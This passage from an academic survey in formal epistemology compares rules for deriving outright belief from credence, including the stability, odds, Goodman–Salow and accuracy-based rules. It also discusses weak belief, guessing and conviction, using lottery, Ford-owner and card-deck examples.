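In a fair lottery, a person who asks which ticket will win can't believe that any particular ticket will lose, because if she learned, for example, that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 would lose would drop to one half. Many philosophers welcome this result. Genin describes a similar case, found by Kelly and Lin, in which it is much less welcome. A doctor examines a patient named Job and assigns probability 1/2 to his surviving exactly one month, 1/4 to exactly two, 1/8 to exactly three, and so on. Her credence that he will not survive the year is above 0.999. But suppose her strongest belief is that he will survive at most n months. If she learned that he had survived at least n, her credence in that belief would drop to one half. The belief is therefore unstable for every n, so she can't believe even that Job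 will be dead in ten years.

A tiny change in the doctor's credences can greatly change what she may believe. If she moves a probability of 0.001 from the third month to the first, she may believe that Job will be dead within two months. If she also has to adopt the strongest proposition that is stable at 0.5, she must believe that he will survive exactly one month, although her credence in that is only 0.501.

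Eric Raidl and Niels Skovgaard-Olsen objected in 2017 that stability is a reasonable condition on knowledge but too strict for belief. One could answer that a rational belief must at least be a candidate for knowledge, and that an unstable belief is not. But the doctor seems to know that Job won't live another ten years, even though this belief is unstable.

The rule also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, describes someone who loses a belief because she starts wondering about an irrelevant coin, and the same can happen with the Ford. Take t = 0.5, so that the visitor believes that the car is Alice's. If she also wonders how a fair coin has landed, there are six possibilities instead of three: Alice with heads or tails (0.3 each), Bob with heads or tails (0.15 each), and nobody with heads or tails (0.05 each). The worst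 news for her belief would leave one Alice possibility and all four non-Alice possibilities. Her credence in Alice would then be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which is below t, so the belief is no longer stable. She can now believe only "Alice or Bob", and if she wonders about a second coin, she can't believe that either.

Branden Fitelson and Gerhard Schurz noticed the problem independently. Schurz proved that if a person's threshold is t, dividing every possibility into t/(1 − t) or more parts always removes some of her beliefs. For a threshold of 0.9, nine parts are enough. One may reply, as Levi held, that belief is relative to a question, but it is easier to accept that the visitor's beliefs depend on whether she is asking about Alice's children than that they depend on a coin with no connection to the car. This seems the most serious objection to the rule because it doesn't rely on any contested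 view about lotteries or statistics.

Staffel's main argument does rely on such views. She asks whether stability can explain why bare statistics do not justify belief, and finds that it can in the simplest case. If a bus causes an accident in a town where 90 of the 100 buses are blue, it is natural to treat each bus as a possibility with a probability of 0.01. In the worst case, new evidence would rule out all but one of the blue buses and none of the ten others. The credence that a blue bus caused the accident would then fall to about 0.09, so the belief is unstable. If instead a witness who is right 90% of the time says that the bus was blue, it is natural to consider only two possibilities, blue and not blue. The belief that the bus was blue then has a stable credence of 0.9.

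The explanation fails when the statistics are uneven. In another of Staffel's examples, exactly one of six people at a football match jumped the fence. Each sat in a different section, and based on the share of fence-jumpers in each section, you give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 of being the one who jumped. At t = 0.5, "it was one of the first two" is stable, since even the worst news, that the first person did not jump, leaves it a credence of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. You may therefore believe that the third person paid, on statistics alone and with a credence of only 0.89, yet you may not believe that a ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery will lose.

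Leitgeb allows the stakes and a person's interests and attention to help determine the threshold, so he could say that only a threshold of 1 is appropriate in such cases. Staffel replies that those factors, not stability, would then explain the threshold. She adds that stability cannot serve as a minimum requirement supplemented by these factors, because it forbids beliefs that seem reasonable, such as the belief that was lost because of the coin.

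### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Lin and Kelly approached the problem by looking at how beliefs change when someone learns something new. With a threshold of 0.7, the visitor stops believing that the car is not Bob's when a colleague tells her that somebody in the office owns it. If she also closes her beliefs under conjunction, she starts out believing that the car is Alice's and has to give that up too, which is strange because the colleague has only confirmed something that this belief already implied.

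She might try requiring more confidence for a disjunction than for a single answer, say 0.85 rather than 0.65. At first she believes only "Alice or Bob". If she learns that somebody in the office owns the car, her credence in Alice rises to 0.67, and she concludes that the car is not Bob's. She concludes the same if she learns that nobody there owns it. So she will believe that the car is not Bob's whichever she learns, but she does not believe it now. Lin and Kelly report a proof that, for any question with three or more answers, every combination of thresholds below 1 leads to at least one of these two problems.

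Under their own rule, a person rejects an answer if another answer is more than t times as probable, and believes that the truth is among the rest. Levi had proposed a rule of this form in 1996. With t = 4, the visitor rejects "nobody", because "Alice" is six times as probable, but keeps "Bob", because "Alice" is only twice as probable. She therefore believes "Alice or Bob".

Once she has made these comparisons, she can put the numbers away. All she has to remember is that Alice beats nobody, and that neither of them beats Bob or is beaten by him. When news arrives, she crosses out the answers that it excludes and believes that the truth is among the remaining answers that no other remaining answer beats. Yoav Shoham had proposed this way of revising beliefs in 1987. It always gives the same result as conditionalizing and applying the odds rule to the new credences:

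| She learns that… | Answers left unbeaten | New credences | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| it is not Alice's | Bob, nobody | 0.75 and 0.25 | 3, not decisive |
| it is not Bob's | Alice | 0.86 and 0.14 | 6, decisive |
| somebody in the office owns it | Alice, Bob | 0.67 and 0.33 | 2, not decisive |

The two methods agree because conditionalizing multiplies the probabilities of all the surviving answers by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. Lin and Kelly call this agreement tracking. Genin illustrates its value with a person who relies only on outright beliefs on Monday, revising them as she learns things. Overnight she does the hard work of conditionalizing on everything she learned, in case Tuesday brings a decision that requires exact credences. If her rule tracks conditionalization, her beliefs on Tuesday morning will match the ones she went to bed with, but otherwise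 they may differ.

The doctor can have beliefs on this rule. With t = 100, she believes that Job will survive at most seven months, because one month is 128 times as probable as eight. Adding irrelevant coin tosses does not remove such beliefs, because splitting every answer in the same way leaves the ratios between corresponding parts unchanged. Splitting only some of the answers, however, can change beliefs. If the visitor asks which of Alice's six children the car is for, and each has a probability of 0.1, Bob becomes the most probable answer, at 0.3, but he is only three times as probable as any other, so she has no belief about who owns the car.

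### Why a rule cannot have everything

On the odds rule, the visitor gives up "Alice or Bob" when she learns that the car is not Alice's, as she does with a threshold of 0.8. The rule therefore violates Preservation. Lin and Kelly proved that this was no accident. They call an acceptance rule sensible if it meets four conditions:

- For each answer to the question, a person following the rule accepts that answer over a whole region of possible credences, not just at isolated points.
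- Over some other region, she accepts a disjunction of answers without accepting any one of them.
- She never accepts a contradiction.
- If she accepts an answer, she would still accept it if her credence in it were higher and her credences in the other answers kept their proportions.

Their theorem is that when a question has at least three answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditionalization satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation.

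The visitor's case shows how the conflict arises. Suppose that her beliefs after each piece of news are the ones in the last table. If both postulates hold, then after learning something compatible with her earlier beliefs, she believes just what follows from those beliefs and the news. When she learns that the car is not Bob's, she concludes that it is Alice's, so she must already have ruled out "nobody". (She can't have believed that it was Bob's, because learning that somebody in the office owned it would then not have left her undecided between him and Alice.) But if she had ruled out "nobody", she should conclude that the car is Bob's when she learns that it is not Alice's, and she does not. No initial state of belief fits all three rows, because the gap between Alice and nobody is large enough to be decisive, while the gaps between Alice and Bob and between Bob and nobody are not.

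The stability rule, set at 0.8, leads to the same three conclusions after the three pieces of news, but the visitor's initial beliefs differ. On the odds rule she believes "Alice or Bob" and violates Preservation when she learns that the car is not Alice's. On the stability rule she begins with no opinion and violates Inclusion when she learns that it is not Bob's, since she then concludes that it is Alice's, which does not follow from anything she believed. Whether she learns that the car is Bob's or that it is not, she will believe that somebody in the office owns it, yet she does not believe this now. A defender of stability has to accept such failures of reasoning by cases to keep Preservation.

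The looser Humean thesis avoids the theorem because it does not determine a person's beliefs from her credences. It allows her to follow AGM by choosing a different threshold after each new piece of evidence. Her beliefs then depend partly on her earlier beliefs, so two people with the same credences and the same interests may rationally hold different beliefs.

If we define revision as conditionalizing and then reapplying the stability rule, the rule automatically tracks conditionalization. Lin and Kelly wanted a way of revising beliefs that does not use the probabilities. In *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, Mierzewski (2025) worked out what such a method would be for the stability rule. He considered functions that assign to each possible piece of evidence the strongest proposition a person would believe after learning it. His theorem gives necessary and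 sufficient conditions for such a function to come from the stability rule and some probability measure over finitely many possibilities.

A ranking of answers by plausibility, like the one the odds rule uses, will not work. At 0.8, the visitor concludes that the car is Alice's when she learns that it is not Bob's, so "Alice" would have to rank above "nobody". But then the visitor should have ruled out "nobody" from the start, and she did not. Mierzewski instead needs a variant of conditions that Dana Scott formulated in 1964 for comparisons of probability. They rest on the idea that if two equally long lists of propositions cover every possibility the same number of times, the lists have the same total probability, so the propositions in one cannot all be more probable than their partners in the other. Such conditions do not use numbers, but they reproduce a good deal of probabilistic reasoning.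 Mierzewski describes the result as much less qualitative than the usual theories of belief revision. It settles the mathematical question about stability, but offers little to anyone who hoped to use outright belief to avoid thinking about probabilities.

### Goodman and Salow's rule

The odds rule has a more worrying fault than violating Preservation. It can require belief in something very improbable, as Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow point out in *Belief Revision from Probability*. Suppose you hold a deck of cards and are 90% sure that it is an ordinary deck of 52. Otherwise it is a trick deck containing only aces of spades. You ask whether the deck is ordinary and, if so, which card you will draw. This question has 53 answers. The trick deck has a probability of 0.1, and the ordinary deck with each particular card has a probability of about 0.017. The trick deck is almost six times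 as probable as any other answer, so with t = 4 the rule requires you to believe that you are holding it, although your credence is only 0.1. Levi's rule of 1967 had the same fault, as the example of the detective with 100 suspects showed.

Goodman and Salow's rule keeps the comparison between answers but adds a minimum probability. A person following it ranks the answers from most to least probable and goes down the list until their total probability reaches a threshold t, including any that tie with the last one. She then believes that the truth is among those answers. Statisticians use the same method to find the narrowest range of values that has, for example, a 95% probability of containing an unknown quantity. With t = 0.8, the visitor starts with Alice (0.6), adds Bob, which brings the total to 0.9, and stops, so she believes "Alice or Bob". In the card case, the rule keeps her from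 believing that the deck is a trick one, because the probability of that is 0.1, far below any reasonable threshold.

This rule violates both Preservation and Inclusion, and Goodman and Salow defend both violations with one example. Somebody will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. As with the doctor, the probabilities are 1/2 for one toss, 1/4 for two, and so on. With t = 0.99, you believe that heads will come within seven tosses. If the first toss lands tails, you are in the same position as before, so you now believe that heads will come within the next seven. You have given up your belief that it would come by the seventh toss, though you never believed that the first would land heads. This seems right, since the tosses are independent. It is a better counterexample to Preservation than the rented Ford because the probabilities are not in dispute.

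Suppose you walk away before the first toss, and somebody later tells you that heads came within the first seven tosses. You already believed this, but your evidence is now stronger, so you go on to believe that heads came within the first six. Goodman and Salow find this unsurprising, because a belief that goes beyond your evidence is not itself evidence. When you confirm it, you learn something and may draw further conclusions. Unlike the plain threshold rule, their rule guarantees that you never lose a belief by learning something you already believed.

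The table compares the four rules, assuming the evidence simply rules out some of the answers. The first row uses a threshold of 0.8 and odds of 4.

| | Plain threshold | Stability rule | Odds rule | Goodman and Salow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial belief about the Ford | Alice or Bob | None | Alice or Bob | Alice or Bob |
| Beliefs always closed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs always probable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
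| Preservation | No | Yes | No | No |
| No belief lost by confirming another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inclusion | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor can believe that Job will die within ten years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wondering about a fair coin never changes beliefs about the Ford, whatever the threshold or odds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can believe that a given ticket will lose a large fair lottery, asking which will win | Yes | No | No | No |

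Goodman and Salow's rule gives up more logical principles than the others, but its results in the cases are the most believable of the three rules that keep closure. This is a reason to doubt that uncertain belief must satisfy Preservation and Inclusion, though someone who thinks that to believe something is to settle the matter may give the principles more weight than the cases.

All three rules that keep closure depend on the choice of question. If the visitor combines the Ford with the roll of a die and divides her possibilities into ten of equal probability, as in Douven and Williamson's theorem, none of these rules allows her any belief about the car. Goodman and Salow give a more natural case. You are about to toss a fair coin 100 times, and it seems reasonable to believe that it won't land heads more than 90 times. The rules allow this belief if you ask how many heads there will be.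 If you ask for the exact sequence of heads and tails, all the answers are equally probable and the rules allow you no beliefs about them.

The coarser question seems better, but choosing it weakens the case for the odds rule. If the first toss lands tails, 49 heads becomes more probable than 51, although neither is ruled out. Because the ratios between the answers' probabilities have changed, you can no longer revise your beliefs just by eliminating answers and keeping the rest in the same order.

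Goodman and Salow take a worse case, also involving a deck of cards, from Ian Hacking's 1967 review of Levi's book. Your credence that the deck is ordinary is 0.2. The other 0.8 is spread evenly over 52 trick decks, each made up of a single card repeated. You ask which deck you hold. With t = 3 you believe it is the ordinary one, because that is 13 times as probable as any trick deck. But whatever card you draw, the matching trick deck will then be four times as probable as the ordinary one, so you will believe you hold that trick deck. You can therefore foresee, before drawing, that you will reverse your belief. On Goodman and Salow's rule this cannot happen if t is above one half.

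Goodman and Salow suggest that the relevant question is usually the one under discussion when someone says what a person believes. That would explain why it sounds right to say you believe there won't be more than 90 heads, but wrong once the conversation has turned to exact sequences. Their suggestion helps the visitor less if she is thinking about the Ford on her own with several questions in mind, because she still has to decide which question to base her plans on.

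## Belief as the most accurate answer or the best guess, 2015–2025

Leitgeb, Lin and Kelly, and Goodman and Salow all began by requiring that a person's beliefs be logically closed, and then looked for a rule that would also keep them probable. Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2015) began with what a person might want from her beliefs. Its title character loves believing truths, hates believing falsehoods and cares about nothing else. Like Makinson's writer, she believes every claim in her new book and also that the book contains a mistake. She knows that at least one of these beliefs is false and at least one is true, and she wonders whether the true beliefs outweigh the false ones.

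### A threshold from truth and error

Suppose that a true belief is worth R to her, a false one costs her W, and having no belief about a proposition is worth 0. If her credence in the proposition is c, the expected value of believing it is:

c × R − (1 − c) × W

This is positive when c is above W/(R + W), so she does best to believe any proposition with a credence above that threshold. If R is 1 and W is 4, the threshold is 0.8. The visitor who wonders who owns the Ford has a credence of 0.9 that somebody in the office owns it, and believing this has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Her credence that the car isn't Bob's is 0.7, and believing that has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so she should suspend judgement.

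If the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members, an agent can decide about each proposition separately and still get the best total. The Lockean thesis follows, with a threshold that depends on how much the agent minds error. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives the same derivation, credits Easwaran with proving it first, and presents it as part of the research programme that Joyce's accuracy argument for probabilism started. Hempel and Levi had also weighed truth against error, but they allowed only closed sets of beliefs. Dorst thinks they would otherwise have arrived at the Lockean thesis too.

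Someone who scores each proposition separately won't lose her beliefs about the Ford by wondering about a coin, as she could under the stability rule. But she will have inconsistent beliefs about lotteries. In a fair lottery with ten tickets, the visitor's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.9, so she should believe it of all ten. She knows that nine of these beliefs are true and one is false, so she scores 9 − 4 = 5, compared with 0 if she suspended judgement about all ten. If she made her beliefs consistent by giving up the one about ticket 10, she would score 9 if ticket 10 won and 4 if it didn't, an average of 4.5. Closure would require her to believe also that all ten tickets will lose, which is certainly false and would lower her score by 4.

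### Coherence without consistency

That argument starts from the visitor's credences. Easwaran also wanted a requirement on beliefs that doesn't mention credences, and he borrowed Joyce's idea of comparing states of opinion in every possible situation. One set of beliefs dominates another if it scores at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Easwaran calls a set coherent if no other set dominates it.

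Easwaran and Branden Fitelson had worked out a version of this for people who have an opinion about everything, so that they believe exactly one of each proposition and its negation. In that version the score is just the number of errors. Take a lottery with three tickets, one of which will win:

| Beliefs | Errors if ticket 1 wins | Errors if ticket 2 wins | Errors if ticket 3 wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
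| Each ticket will win | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each ticket will lose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket 1 will win, the others will lose | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who believes that each ticket in a lottery will win can see, without knowing anything about the draw, that it would be more accurate to believe that each will lose. Someone who believes that each will lose knows that she has made an error, but no other set of beliefs is sure to be at least as accurate as hers, so her beliefs are coherent even though they are inconsistent. Every consistent set of opinions is also coherent, because it contains no errors in at least one possible case. So is every set whose members are all more likely than not on the person's evidence. People who disagree about whether consistency or evidence matters more can therefore both accept coherence as a requirement.

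If people may also suspend judgement, coherence depends partly on R and W. Believing that each of the three tickets will lose now scores 2R − W whichever ticket wins, so suspending judgement about all three, which scores 0, is better if W is more than twice R. If W is 4 and R is 1, inconsistent beliefs of this kind score better than suspending judgement only in lotteries with more than five tickets.

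Two logical requirements hold whenever W is greater than R. First, nobody should believe both a proposition and its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so the pair scores R − W, which is less than the 0 for believing neither. Second, anyone who believes a proposition should also believe what follows from it. Suppose someone believes that the car is Alice's but not that somebody in the office owns it. Believing only the weaker claim instead would score the same if the car belongs to Alice or to nobody in the office, and better if it belongs to Bob. Easwaran thus gets closure for single premises but not for several together. Kyburg kept the same constraints.

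### Credences as a summary

Easwaran says that a probability function represents a person's beliefs if it gives every believed proposition at least W/(R + W) and every other proposition at most that. He proved that if the function also gives every possibility a positive probability, the beliefs are coherent, because any set of beliefs that dominated them would have a higher expected score, and no set does.

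The proof does not require the person to have credences. Easwaran therefore reverses the usual Bayesian picture, on which credences are the real state of mind and talk of belief is a rough description of it. He takes the beliefs to be real and the probability function to be a tool for summarizing them and showing that they are coherent, so he need not explain what credences are or why they should be infinitely precise. For example, someone about to toss a fair coin believes that its chance of landing heads is one half and has no belief about whether it will land heads, and Easwaran does not need to add that she has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads.

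Many probability functions can represent the same beliefs. Suppose the visitor believes that somebody in the office owns the Ford, and has no stronger belief about who owns it. With a threshold of 0.8, credences of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody represent her, but so do 0.3 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob. Her beliefs about the car alone don't show whether she thinks Alice or Bob is more likely to own it, but her other beliefs might. Suppose there is also a lottery with ten tickets. With the credences that favour Alice, she would believe "the car is Alice's or one of the first six tickets will win" (0.84) but not "the car is Bob's or one of the first six tickets will win" (0.72). For Easwaran, being more confident of Alice than of Bob consists in having patterns of belief like this.

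Easwaran admits several gaps in his account. Some coherent sets of beliefs have no probability function that represents them. The smallest examples involve four possibilities and don't arise if W is more than three times R. He hoped that a similar limit would work for larger numbers of possibilities. Ian Hacking asked him what should happen when a person comes to mind error less. If the visitor's W falls from 4 to 2, her threshold falls to 2/3. Under the credences that favour Alice, she should now believe that the car isn't Bob's, and under those that favour Bob, she should believe that it isn't Alice's. Her old beliefs don't determine which of these to adopt. The most serious gap concerns action. The cook with a doubtful egg needs to know how doubtful it is, and Easwaran leaves it to others to explain how beliefs could guide her without numbers.

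Dorst uses the same mathematics to argue for the opposite conclusion, that beliefs reduce to credences. He imagines a philosopher who claims to have discovered a new mental state, "thredence", which a person has whenever her credence is at least 0.3 and below 0.4. Thredence explains nothing that credence does not, so there is no reason to believe in it. Dorst argues that if a rational person's beliefs can be inferred from her credences and what matters in the context, separate beliefs are no more real than thredences. The comparison is not quite fair, because thredence is defined by a range of credences. The argument would also threaten intentions, if a theory of rational choice let us infer them from a person's beliefs and desires. Dorst would reply that intentions explain behaviour that beliefs and desires do not, whereas outright beliefs explain nothing beyond what credences do. He thinks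 that sets of credence functions can represent imperfect reasoners better than a single function plus beliefs.

He is also unpersuaded by Ross and Schroeder's argument that a person with a false belief is simply wrong, while a person with high credence in a falsehood is only partly wrong. A student who scores 98 out of 100 has the best possible grade but not the best possible score, and nobody concludes that grades are something over and above scores.

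### Objections to the scoring

The threshold is only as well motivated as R, the value a person places on believing a truth, and W, how much she minds believing a falsehood. Easwaran follows William James, who attributed differences in caution to our "passional nature". Someone who minds an error five times as much as she values a truth has a threshold of 5/6, and someone who minds it one and a half times as much has a threshold of 0.6. A threshold derived this way is easier to make sense of than a bare number. But it allows a person whose W is barely above R to believe that a coin will land heads because its chance of doing so is 51%, a result Hempel found far too liberal.

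Dorst doubts that even one person has a single threshold. Most of us think a fair coin will land heads at least once in three tosses, which has a probability of 0.875, but if a study gave a 0.9 chance that some new particle exists, we would want more data before believing in it. He therefore lets R and W vary with the proposition and the context. A physicist working on black holes has little use for the truth that garbage disposals destroy spoons, while a detective looking for a murder weapon may care about it a great deal. Dorst concedes that varying thresholds could fit almost any pattern of belief, so the view has content only if something independent of the person's beliefs determines R and W.

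The assumption that the scores of separate beliefs add up is harder to defend. Someone might value a unified account, so that the worth of one belief depends on the others. Dorst replies by imagining a person who forms her beliefs one at a time. Believing the last proposition will improve her state if it is true and worsen it if it is false, so there is some threshold for believing it, which may depend on what she already believes. But the order in which she considers propositions can't affect which ones it is rational to believe, just as renumbering exam questions can't change which answers are rational. Dorst concludes that each proposition must have a threshold that doesn't depend on her other beliefs.

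This argument assumes that adding a true belief always makes a set of beliefs better. Anyone who values consistency will deny it. Suppose a woman believes that one of ten tickets will win and that the first nine will lose. If she adds the belief that the tenth will lose, she may gain a truth, but she gives up any chance that all her beliefs are true. Levi's rule also does not refer to order, since it compares whole answers to a question, and it leads to closed beliefs. So Dorst and his opponents disagree about whether truth is the only thing that makes a set of beliefs good, not about order.

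Clayton Littlejohn objected in 2015 that accuracy is the wrong thing to care about. Someone who believes that a lottery ticket has lost, based only on the odds, doesn't know that it has lost, even if the belief is true. If we want knowledge from our beliefs, we should assign a gain of R to beliefs that are knowledge and a loss of W to all others. The calculation is otherwise the same, but the threshold now applies to a person's credence that she would know the proposition if she believed it. For someone who relies only on the odds, that credence is 0, so she should not believe that the ticket has lost, however large the lottery. An author may still be confident, for each claim in her book, that she knows it, while being sure that she doesn't know them all. This change would rule out inconsistent beliefs about lotteries but allow them in the preface case, which roughly matches intuition. Littlejohn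 (2024) argues that, on at least one important notion of belief, someone can rationally hold beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent.

Accuracy may not support Easwaran's tolerance of inconsistent beliefs. In *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, Carter and Goldstein hypothesize that a person never comes to know less because her evidence has become more accurate. From this they derive that nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent set of claims.

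Pursuing accuracy can also conflict with following the evidence. Hilary Greaves devised a case for credences that adapts easily to outright belief. A woman can see a child in front of her. She knows that ten other, mind-reading children will all come out to play if she believes that there is no child there, and that otherwise each has an even chance of coming out. Suppose a true belief gains R = 1 and a false one loses W = 4. Believing what she sees would score 1, since she should suspend judgement about the others. Denying it would score 10 − 4 = 6, because she would have ten true beliefs about the others and one false belief. Easwaran and Dorst avoid this result by comparing sets of beliefs in situations that do not depend on what the person believes. That is sensible, but it means that the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the world as it is, not to have as many true beliefs as possible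 by any means.

### Whether belief is weak

Philosophers who accept a threshold of confidence for belief have usually assumed that it is high. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argued from how people ordinarily talk that it is not. They rejected the thesis that evidence good enough for believing something is also good enough for asserting it. They argued that believing a proposition requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence.

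Dorst, who used to hold that nobody should believe that her lottery ticket will lose, changed his mind because of this evidence. He sets out several comparisons:

- "Tim thinks the dog is outside, but he doesn't believe she is" sounds odd, which suggests that thinking and believing are the same state.
- "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is" also sounds odd, so it seems that finding something probable is enough for thinking it.
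- "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will" sounds fine. "It will rain, but I'm not sure it will" does not, so asserting seems to require more than thinking.

People also say they think something is true on the basis of purely statistical evidence. Someone who sees that the chance of rain is 70% will say "I think it will rain", and nobody objects that her evidence is only statistical.

The credence required for belief can even be below one half. Suppose three horses have chances of winning of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Asked who will win, most people would say they think the first horse will, although it probably won't. No fixed threshold can explain this, because a threshold of 0.45 or lower would also let them think that the first horse will lose, in which they have a credence of 0.55.

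Dorst explains such answers by supposing that a question changes the penalty for error. In one example, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If R is 1 and W is 2 for every proposition, the threshold is 2/3, and a person has no belief about whether Steve will win. When somebody asks her who she thinks will win, she can worry less about naming the wrong person, so W falls for these answers. Once it falls to about 0.92, the threshold is 0.48, and she thinks that Steve will win. If a single rival called Peterson holds the other 520 tickets, W has to fall only until the threshold reaches 0.52 for her to think that Peterson will win. If Steve has five tickets and 995 people have one each, she will say that she has no idea. For her to answer "Steve", W would have to fall below 1/199 of R, and a simple question doesn't lower it that far. She might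 still name Steve if someone begged her for her best guess.

Dorst requires that the disvalue of falsely believing an answer always exceed the value of truly believing its negation. So when a question makes it less bad to be wrong that Steve will win, it also makes it less valuable to be right that he will lose, which raises the threshold for believing that he will lose. This stops a person from believing both that he will win and that he will lose.

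### Belief as a guess

Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern developed a theory of guessing in 2021, and Ben Holguín proposed at about the same time that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand. Dorst and Mandelkern hold that a good guess trades accuracy against information, the two values in Levi's rule. In their theory, a false answer is worth nothing, and a true one is worth J^x, where x is the share of possible answers it rules out and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the person cares about being informative. The expected value of an answer is therefore its probability multiplied by J^x.

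For the visitor and the Ford, the best three options are as follows:

| Answer | Credence | Share ruled out | Value if J = 1.2 | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| Alice or Bob | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
| One of the three answers is right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A visitor who cares little for information will not commit to one name. If J is 2, she guesses "Alice or Bob", and if J is 5, she guesses "Alice". "Bob" is never the best guess, because "Alice" is equally informative and more probable. Dorst and Mandelkern also use the theory to explain why people judge it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The longer description may be the better guess, because it is more informative and only slightly less probable. People may be reporting which guess is better,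 not which is more probable.

Holguín accepts that a person may rationally think something in which she has a very low credence, provided that it is her best guess. On this account, her thoughts about a question are closed under entailment, since whatever follows from her guess is part of it. What she thinks is also partly up to her, because the same credences may allow her to answer either "Alice" or "Alice or Bob". What a person thinks therefore does not supervene on her credences, and Dorst's reduction works only if the context settles what her credences leave open.

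Levi's rule led the detective to believe that his first suspect was guilty, although the man was almost certainly innocent. This is a serious fault if believing it commits him to treating the man as guilty, but not in a theory of guessing, because a detective who says "if I had to guess, the first one" has not committed himself to an arrest. However, a belief of this kind is of little use. Someone who thinks that Steve will win the lottery, with a credence of 0.48, should not assert that he will, bet on him at even odds or make plans that depend on his winning. Holton, and Ross and Schroeder, cannot have meant this kind of belief when they argued that people need beliefs to simplify their reasoning.

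Dorst agrees, and assigns those tasks to certainty, which he takes to vary with context, as Clarke and Greco do. He adds that statistics alone can make a person highly confident but not certain. He thinks the philosophers' "outright belief" is a "mongrel" of two states, the ordinary one of being confident enough and the theoretically important one of being sure.

### Thinking, being convinced and being certain

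The linguistic evidence is less one-sided than Dorst's examples suggest. Clarke identifies two tests that Hawthorne and colleagues use to show that a verb expresses a weak attitude. One depends on negation. "She doesn't think it will rain" normally means that she thinks it won't, whereas "she isn't certain that it will rain" doesn't mean that she is certain it won't. "Believe" behaves like "think". But Clarke argues that English has several other expressions for attributing belief, all of which fail both tests. Even if "believe" refers to something weak, ordinary speakers may also have a concept of strong belief. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* adds that defenders of weak belief have trouble applying their own method consistently to beliefs in conditionals.

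Silva, in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, argues that writers on weak belief have overlooked being convinced, a state between thinking and being certain. Kant had already ranked opinion, conviction and certainty by how firmly a person holds something to be true. Silva finds the same order in English and German. Someone who is certain of something is convinced of it, and someone who is convinced of it thinks it, but neither inference holds in reverse. It makes sense to say "I think she has arrived, but I'm not convinced" or "I'm convinced, but not certain".

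Silva explains this order by degrees of conviction, which are distinct from credence and measure roughly how strongly a person is disposed to rely on a proposition. Thinking, being convinced and being certain are levels on this scale. The disposition resembles Ross and Schroeder's default disposition to treat something as true, except that it varies in strength. A follower of Foley might instead give each state its own level of credence. Silva rejects this because a person can be extremely confident of something without being convinced of it, or even without thinking it. The holder of one ticket in a million may have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose and remain unconvinced, yet be convinced by a friend's word that a party is on Saturday, with a credence of only 0.95.

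The scale fits conviction better than it fits thinking. If thinking is a low level of reliance, anyone who thinks that Steve will win must be disposed to rely a little on his winning. But a person who names Steve because she was asked for a name may not rely on it at all. Silva could answer that she is only guessing and doesn't think he will win, while Holguín would say that thinking is just guessing in this sense.

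The word "belief" therefore covers at least two states, and some of the older disputes look different once we separate them. Buchak held that a bare statistic can't justify the belief that Jake took the phone, while Dorst holds that one often justifies belief. They need not disagree, because "I think it was Jake" may be a reasonable answer to someone who asks for a guess and still be no basis for blaming him. A similar distinction matters for closure, which holds for guesses about a single question and for certainties, but has to be given up by anyone who believes whatever they are confident enough in to risk being wrong.

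Choosing a meaning for "belief" does not settle whether conviction is a separate state. Dorst's account uses only credences, so he must say that a person who is convinced by her friend is either certain for the moment or merely confident. If she is certain, he must explain why she readily admits that she might be wrong. If she is merely confident, he must explain why she makes plans around Saturday but won't throw away a lottery ticket, even though she is more confident that the ticket will lose than she is of what her friend told her. He can answer that she gains almost nothing by throwing away the ticket, whereas she has to plan for some day. That explains her behaviour in this case. A defender of conviction would have to find a case where the stakes and credences are the same for two propositions and the person still relies on only one of them.

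## Credence as a kind of belief, 2020–2026

Easwaran treated outright beliefs as the real states of mind and credences as a summary of the pattern they form. A belief-first view can also reduce each credence to a single outright belief. On this view, the visitor's credence of 0.9 that somebody in the office owns the Ford is an outright belief that it is 90% probable that somebody there owns it. The number is part of what she believes rather than a measure of how strongly she believes it.

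Few philosophers defended the view that credence is a kind of belief at length before 2020, though some came close. Gilbert Harman, in a 1986 book and again in *Change in view* (2008), treated explicit belief as all-or-nothing for the purposes of reasoning. He allowed degrees elsewhere, as with implicit beliefs, which vary in how easily a person can infer them from her explicit ones. Lance (1995) argued that Bayesian decision theory depends on something like outright belief, because a decision maker has to accept some empirical claims, or give them probability 1, before she can apply it. A cook listing the possible outcomes of adding a sixth egg to five others, for example, takes for granted that a rotten one would ruin the rest. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, read Lance as also identifying credences with beliefs about fair odds or rational probabilities.

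### Which probability the belief is about

In 2004 David Christensen objected that the view fails on every reading of "probable". Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated on Friday's test. If probabilities are frequencies, she must believe that people cheated in four out of ten cases of some relevant kind, but she may never have thought about any such class. If the probability is her own credence, the view is circular, because it explains her credence as a belief about her credence.

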